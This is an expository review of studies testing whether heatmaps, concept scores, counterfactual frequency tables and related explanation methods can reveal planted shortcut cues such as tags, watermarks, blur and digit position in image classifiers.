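A heatmap is poorly suited to showing a compression cue, because it shows only where the evidence lies. Suppose a score of 8 came entirely from compression, and layer-wise relevance propagation divided it evenly among the 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 image. Each pixel would receive about 0.00016, and the map would be uniform. More likely, the relevance would be concentrated in areas of fine detail, which compression rounds off. In a photograph of a dog, that could easily be the fur, and a viewer would conclude that the network had recognised the dog. Saving the same photograph at several compression settings and comparing the network's outputs would expose the dependence, even though the cue is invisible in the picture.

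## Tests of whether explanations reveal such cues, 2022 to 2026

An inspector who doesn't suspect a particular cue has a harder task than someone who already suspects compression and compares a network's predictions at several JPEG settings. To study the harder case, researchers plant a cue in the training images, confirm that a network relies on it, and check whether an explanation of the network's predictions would reveal it.

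In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a network trained to detect arthritis in knee X-rays. The network relies on a hospital's tag in the images, but nobody has told the engineer.

### Cues the inspector doesn't know about

Adebayo and colleagues used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of ten dog breeds. They linked one class to a text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a network relied on the cue, they added it to images that the network had put in other classes. They called the network spurious if more than 85% of those images switched to the cue's class, and normal if fewer than 10% did, whichever cue was added.

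They tested four heatmap methods, as well as concept activation and training-point ranking. Concept activation measures how sensitive a class's score is to a concept, such as a tag, that the user defines with example images. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

They compared heatmaps using a measure of visual similarity where 1 means identical. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. The table gives the range across the four methods for the hand X-rays.

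| Heatmaps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious network on images with the cue, and an ideal map showing only the cue | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Spurious and normal networks, both on images without the cue | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Spurious and normal networks, both on images with the cue | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The heatmaps showed the tag fairly well in tagged images but hardly showed the blur. They also highlighted the tag when the network didn't use it. For the dog photographs, the normal network's plain gradient maps were closer to the ideal tag-only map (0.76) than the spurious network's were (0.71).

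The second row represents an inspector who has only images without the cue. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not alert the inspector to the tag. The scores support this less clearly than the paper suggests, because three of the four methods scored below 0.4, so the two networks' maps did look different. But two normal networks might also differ that much, and a difference alone wouldn't lead the inspector to look for a tag.

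They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some were warned about possible spurious cues and others were not. These are the median ratings for the spurious network, where 1 means "definitely not" and 5 means "definitely":

| Shown with the predictions | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
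| No explanation | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and the concept scores rejected the network. Explanations made the others more hesitant. Without a warning, people who saw heatmaps rated the normal network 4 and the spurious one 3, so the heatmaps helped somewhat but fell far short of leading people to identify the cue.

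Concept activation requires the user to think of the concept first. Someone inspecting a digit network would need to collect images of "ink unusually low in the frame", which few people would think to do unless they already knew about the centring. Adebayo and colleagues also tried a version that finds candidate concepts by cutting images into segments. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

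### Information that people can't see

A viewer may miss evidence of a cue in a network's heatmaps. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replaced the human inspector with a classifier. For each cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They trained the classifier to tell the two kinds apart using explanations from 70 networks of each kind, then tested it on explanations from the other 60.

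On a dataset of simple drawn shapes, the classifier given heatmaps was right about 80% of the time when the cue was a small square in the top left corner, 83% when it was a vertical stripe, and 72% when it was noise over the whole image. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifier was more accurate when given lists of influential training images, at 80% to 89%. With heatmaps for images of the affected class that lacked the cue, it was still right 84% to 90% of the time.

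These results show that the explanations carry information about the cue, but not that someone who doesn't already suspect the cue could use that information. The classifier learned from many networks that researchers had already labelled as relying on that cue, and an engineer who has one network and doesn't know which cues it relies on has no such collection.

Cardozo and colleagues also criticised the similarity scores. In one of their tests, "heatmaps" of random noise scored 0.965 for similarity to the ideal map. Adebayo and colleagues had found that random images usually score close to zero, so what a score means seems to depend heavily on the kind of image.

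### White squares on digits

The planted cue most like a centring cue is a mark whose position depends on the class. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) put a white 4-by-4-pixel square on every training image from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, in a different place for each class. They trained multilayer perceptrons, convolutional networks and vision transformers on these images. A vision transformer divides the image into tiles and learns how to combine information from them.

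Accuracy was nearly perfect on test images with the same marks, but dropped sharply on all four datasets when the marks were absent. The drop was smallest for convolutional networks and largest for vision transformers, with perceptrons in between. Training for longer or with larger steps made the networks more dependent on the marks.

The drop measures that dependence only approximately. Every training image had a square somewhere, so an image without one is unfamiliar, and this could cause some of the errors. Moving the square on a 7 to the place used for 1s would be a more direct test. If the network then classified the 7 as a 1, it would be relying on the square.

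A later version by Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) compared vision transformers with and without positional encodings, which give the network each tile's position in the image. According to the abstract, the transformers without encodings ignored the real image the most, but according to the results section, they did much better than those with encodings and almost as well as convolutional networks. The results section is more plausible, because a transformer without encodings treats the tiles as an unordered collection. It could locate a white square only from indirect signs, such as the square's position within its tile.

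To see what the networks had learned, Suhail and Sethi used network inversion, in which they trained a second network, a generator, to produce images that the classifier would assign to a chosen class. Extra terms in the generator's loss encouraged variety, smoothness and realistic pixel values. The images recovered from convolutional networks kept some of the real objects' features, those from perceptrons mixed features with marks, and those from vision transformers consisted almost entirely of marks. This agrees with the accuracy results, though the comparison is by eye and the extra terms also affect how the images look.

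Inversion would reveal a centring cue much less clearly than a white square. A viewer notices the square at once because it is foreign to a handwritten digit, whereas the low foot of a 7 is part of the digit. If inversion produced a normal-looking 7 with seven blank rows above it, the viewer would see nothing odd, and the picture would look the same whether the classifier relied on the bar, the blank rows or both.

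A planted mark also predicts the class perfectly and can be removed without touching the digit, so the experimenter has a clean test set. No such set exists for centring, because a digit has to be somewhere in the frame and moving it changes the position of every stroke. Finding planted squares is therefore weak evidence that a method would find the blank rows.

### Inputs that matter but say nothing about the class

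Even a correct account of what a network uses can mislead people about the data. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) studied suppressors, which are inputs that are unrelated to the class but help a model remove a disturbance from another input.

Suppose the class is either 1 or −1. The first input is the class plus a disturbance, and the second is the disturbance alone. If the disturbance is either 3 or −3, there are four cases:

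| Class | Disturbance | First input | Second input | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 1 | −3 | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| −1 | −3 | −4 | −3 | −1 |

The second input is 3 or −3 equally often in both classes, so it cannot be used alone to predict the class. No cut-off on the first input separates the classes. But subtracting the second input from the first gives the class every time, so the best linear rule has the weights 1 and −1. Someone reading these weights would conclude that the two inputs are equally informative.

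The suppressor can have a larger weight than the informative input. If the second input contained the disturbance at only a third of its strength, the best rule would multiply that input by −3, and ranking inputs by weight would put the uninformative one first.

Wilming and colleagues calculated that gradients, integrated gradients and several other popular explanation methods all give such an input some importance. So does the pixel-scrambling test that researchers often use to judge heatmaps.

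Counterfactual explanations, which look for a small change that would change the model's answer, have the same problem. In the first case in the table, the inputs are 4 and 3. The smallest change that brings the model to its decision boundary makes both 3.5, so half of the change is to the suppressor. In reality, changing the disturbance wouldn't change the class.

Some methods avoid this by using the training data as well as the model. For example, one calculates how each input varies with the model's output. In the table, the output equals the class, which varies with the first input but not with the second, so the second gets a score of zero. These results are for a linear model with two inputs, but *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already found that many popular methods did poorly on a larger artificial dataset of the same kind.

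A background pixel can easily be a suppressor. If someone scans digits on paper that varies in darkness, a pixel on the bar of a 7 records ink plus paper, while a margin pixel records only paper. A network can subtract the margin from the bar to isolate the ink. The weight picture for 7 would then show a strong negative weight in the margin, just as it would if 7s had unusually blank margins.

MNIST's background is uniformly blank, so this suppressor can't occur there. Pen thickness might have a similar effect. A thick pen could make the foot of a 1 reach a row lower, where ink usually indicates a 7. If another pixel has ink only when the pen is thick, and equally often in 1s and 7s, a network could use that pixel to correct for thickness, and the pixel's weight would then be unrelated to the shape of a 7.

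One can tell these cases apart by counting how often a pixel has ink in each class. In the idealised example of centring by ink, the 1 has ink in rows 4 to 6 and the 7 has none there, so those pixels carry information about the class. A pixel with a large weight but the same frequency of ink in both classes is probably a suppressor. This check needs the dataset and can't be done from the weights alone.

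A score that gives importance to a suppressor fairly describes the model, because the model does use that input, but it is a mistake to read the score as a fact about the class. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues that methods that can't separate suppressors from informative inputs can't answer questions about confounding. That seems right for a heatmap on its own, but it doesn't rule out combining the heatmap with counts from the data.

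### Bright marks light up anyway

In their watermark experiment, Clark and colleagues tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network learned or mostly on what the image looks like. They trained one group of convolutional networks on photographs with watermarks that were more common on dogs, a second on photographs with watermarks spread evenly between cats and dogs, and a third on photographs with no watermarks. The experiment used 9,600 photographs.

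They then gave every network the same test images with and without the watermark and applied five heatmap methods. For each heatmap, they divided the average importance in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. A score of 1 means that the area was no more important than the image average.

Scores were around 2 with the watermark and around 1 without it, for all three kinds of network. The watermark's importance was highest in networks trained without watermarks. Its presence in the test image accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in the scores, depending on the method. Whether it had been informative or evenly spread in training accounted for only 2% to 3%.

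The study had no untrained network for comparison, but it included two calculations that use no network. One was an edge-detection filter, and the other used each pixel's brightness as its importance. Both also gave higher scores to the watermarked area, and the heatmaps often looked much like the edge filter's output.

The result for images without the watermark is the most relevant to the blank rows above a 7. When watermarks are mostly on dogs, a missing watermark is evidence for a cat. A network that relies on the cue should therefore use that area even when it contains no mark, but the scores stayed close to 1. Cardozo and colleagues' classifier could detect a missing cue from heatmaps, so the heatmaps may retain some trace of it, though an average over the area evidently doesn't show it.

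In another experiment, Clark and colleagues reversed the pixel encoding so that dark areas had high values and bright areas had low ones. The pictures were the same, and the retrained networks were about as accurate as before. But three of the five methods now mostly gave the bright watermark less importance instead of more. Like the constant shift that Kindermans and colleagues added to MNIST, the encoding is an arbitrary numerical choice that changes the explanation a viewer sees.

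A second study used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and changed the brightness of whole images. Networks trained with darker animals and lighter vehicles scored 0.97 on similar images and 0.64 when brightness no longer depended on the class. But four of the five methods gave brightness more importance in bright images than in dark ones, however the network had been trained.

A heatmap that highlights a watermark may fairly describe an individual prediction. A watermark can affect the output of a network trained without any, and these networks did slightly worse when half of the test images had watermarks. But someone looking for shortcuts needs to know whether the network learned to associate the watermark with a class, and the highlighting doesn't show that.

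Clark and colleagues used one type of network and the methods' default settings, so other combinations might do better. Their findings still weaken the earlier heatmap evidence. For example, some methods would highlight the sharp edge of a skull-stripped brain even if the network didn't use it. Accuracy on the black-and-white scans is better evidence about the outline, because it doesn't depend on heatmaps.

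### Explanations as a source of hypotheses

People who use heatmaps can reply that they never meant them as proof. Adebayo and colleagues write that, in ordinary practice, someone looks through several heatmaps and forms a hypothesis about the network that then needs testing. The horse tag fits this account, since a heatmap suggested the cue and edited photographs confirmed it.

Removing a suspected cue from the images is a good way to identify false alarms. If a heatmap highlights a harmless watermark, removing the watermark from a few dozen images will show that the model's predictions barely change. The test is less useful for finding missed cues, because researchers only test cues they already suspect. Heatmaps tend to miss cues such as blurred backgrounds, missing marks and blank rows.

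Better ways of summarising heatmaps may produce better hypotheses. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) splits each explanation into several parts that reflect different strategies. One part corresponded to a shortcut based on Chinese characters, and it distinguished images where the network used the shortcut from other images with a score of 0.909 (0.5 is chance). *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into fixed blocks, ranks the blocks by importance, and uses statistical tests to compare the rankings of three models across a dataset. Fixed blocks should suit positional cues if the underlying heatmaps register them.

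Another approach is to look for suspicious patterns in the dataset before training a classifier. In *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023) trained a network to compress each image into 10 or 32 numbers and reconstruct it. They picked the numbers that differed most between classes and varied them one at a time so a person could see how the reconstructed image changed.

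In a set of chest X-rays, one number mainly controlled the patient's position, and patients with COVID-19 appeared closer to the scanner than the others. In photographs of lemons, another number controlled the zoom, and bad lemons tended to be photographed close up. Nobody had reported the lemon cue before. A person needed to check at most three numbers per dataset to find the shortcut. Heatmaps of a lemon classifier highlighted brown patches on bad lemons and the background of good ones, which is only indirect evidence of the zoom cue.

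This is the best evidence here that people can find a positional cue without suspecting it first. However, it shows only that the cue is in the data, and a particular classifier might not use it. The method might also struggle with centred digits, because it works best when the properties of an image vary independently. A digit's height in the MNIST frame depends on its shape, so varying one number might both move the digit and turn it into another. Even in the X-rays, the appearance of the lungs changed along with the patient's position.

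### Counting the edits that change an answer

Counterfactual frequency tables are a way to both find possible shortcuts and test them. Hinns and Martens (2024) introduced them in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*. They used a program to divide images into labelled segments, such as "rock" or "tree", then edited one segment at a time and counted how often editing segments with each label changed the network's answer.

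In a simple test, each MNIST digit had a background colour that depended on its class. Every changed answer in the table came from changing the background to the next class's colour. A heatmap could have shown that the background mattered, but not that its colour did.

A harder test used horses and zebras, with watermarks on 10% of the horse images. Editing a watermark changed the answer in only 1.2% of all images, which put watermarks seventh in the table, behind trees, grass and sky. When Hinns and Martens counted only images where the program had detected the segment, watermarks came first, at 24.5%. Banners followed at 23.8%, so an inspector would have had several candidates to investigate.

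The inspector also has to choose the segments and edits. In this test, Hinns and Martens had told the program to look for watermarks. A program that labels the parts of a digit image would probably treat the whole background as one segment, and nobody would think to edit only the rows above a 7. Filling those rows with ink would also make the image unlike any digit, so a changed answer would be hard to interpret.

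Hinns and Martens also applied SpRAy, the heatmap-sorting procedure, to MNIST digits placed in the four corners of a frame. SpRAy grouped the digits more by corner than by shape, which would be a nuisance if position were unrelated to class.

### What each method can establish

The methods answer different questions about the blank rows above a 7:

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
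|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | Which pixels receive high scores for one prediction | Whether the pixels matter for their shape or their position, and whether blank pixels matter |
| Weight reading | How ink at each place affects a unit or score in a small network | Whether the weight reflects the class, a suppressor or a few unusual images |
| Counterfactual table | How often chosen edits change the network's answers | The effect of segments and edits that nobody chose |
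| Shift test | Whether answers change when only the digit's position does | Whether the network uses position to separate classes or just fails on unfamiliar placements |
| Retraining test | Whether the task is solvable without the cue, and whether the learned features change with the preprocessing | What the original network relied on |

Reading the weights has an advantage for someone who doesn't already suspect a shortcut, because a picture of the weights includes places where the test images are blank. Rohin Shah noticed the band above the 7 this way. But the picture has to be small and clear enough for a person to spot something unexpected, which limits the method to simple networks for now.

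A tester can run a shift test with only a general suspicion that position matters, without guessing which rows or strokes are involved. Separating the results by class and direction can narrow the search.

Retraining requires a more specific hypothesis, because someone has to choose which preprocessing step to change. Its results can also mislead when suppressors are present. In the table of four cases, a model retrained without the second input would make more mistakes, although that input on its own doesn't help predict the class. So neither a drop in accuracy after removing part of an image nor a bright spot in a heatmap proves that the part contained a shortcut.
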